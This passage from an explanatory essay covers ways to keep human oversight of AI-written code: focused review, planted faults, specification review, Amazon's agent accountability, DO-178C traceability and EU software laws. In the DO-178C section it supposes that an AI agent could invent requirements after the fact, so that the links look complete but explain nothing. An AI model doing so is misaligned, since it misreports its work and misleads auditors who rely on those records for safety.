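One practice is to review less code more carefully. If only a tenth of the 90 weekly changes in the example affect critical code, the two senior engineers can each review all nine in four and a half hours. Practitioners suggest concentrating on authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations. It is hard to know in advance which changes are critical. Microsoft's July update seems to be an example, since it was meant to fix an earlier problem.

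Another practice is to make reviewers do more than approve changes. They could predict how the system would behave after the change, or look for faults that the company has planted, as airport security services insert fake weapons into X-ray images. A review that finds nothing can still spread knowledge of the code, but only if the reviewer pays attention.

People could also review specifications instead of code. In SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026), Brooker, an AWS engineer, argues that explicit specifications can guide both the code and its tests, so teams don't have to rely on reading every line. A specification is usually shorter than the code, so reviewers have less to read. But it only describes what the system is supposed to do, and in an outage people would need to know what the system actually does.

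Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, and the logs show whom it acted for. Automatic limits block destructive actions. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible, even if they approved none of the steps. This gives people a reason to be careful, but an engineer can accept full responsibility for a script without reading it.

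### Tracing code to requirements in aircraft

Aviation regulators ask for much more evidence about code. Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011. Its five levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. At the three strictest levels, developers must link each piece of code to a detailed requirement, that requirement to a more general one, and so on up to what the aircraft needs. They must be able to follow these links in both directions, and must also link the requirements to tests and their results.

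If the cloud company followed the standard, its records would link the number 30 to a requirement that the system not replace servers while a switch restarts, and to a test that simulates a restart. Developers normally have to remove code that serves no requirement, and they have to record the reason for any requirement they add that doesn't follow from a higher one. An engineer who wanted to shorten the wait would therefore find out why it exists, provided the records were correct.

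At the strictest levels, the standard requires someone other than the developer to do many of the checks, though a tool can sometimes do them instead. It doesn't require any particular person to understand the whole program, and it doesn't forbid AI-written code. An auditor can pick a requirement and ask the developers to show how the code meets it. This tests their records and, to some extent, their understanding.

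This work is slow and expensive, and the standard covers only software on board aircraft, not an airline's booking system or the bank's web server. AI could make the links much cheaper to produce, but an agent could also invent requirements afterwards to match whatever the code does, so that the links are complete but don't explain anything.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers far more software. It applies to most hardware and software products that companies sell in the EU, including the online processing that a product needs to work. Cloud services sold on their own mostly come under other rules. As adopted, the act takes effect in stages:

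| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties |

Manufacturers will have to assess their products' security risks, take care in choosing third-party components and list at least the direct dependencies. They must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its maintainers and share any fix they make.

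The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold earlier. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first warning requires little understanding of the code, but the later reports must describe the flaw and what the company has done about it.

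Open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, have lighter duties. They must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development. They don't face fines. The act imposes no duties on an unpaid individual such as xz's Lasse Collin. Companies that build a library like his into their products have to examine it themselves.

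The act may encourage manufacturers to employ people who know the code, because promising years of fixes is risky without them. But it does not require anyone to show that a person could explain the code, so a manufacturer could also comply by having an AI system find and fix the flaws or by paying another company to do it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can properly understand what the systems can and can't do. The requirement applies to the AI system itself, and an ordinary program doesn't become a high-risk AI system just because an AI wrote it.

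Laws and certification standards require someone to take responsibility for the software, and often to keep evidence about it. The Linux kernel and LLVM projects go further and expect contributors to understand the code they submit, but they can enforce this only by asking questions and rejecting changes from people who can't answer.
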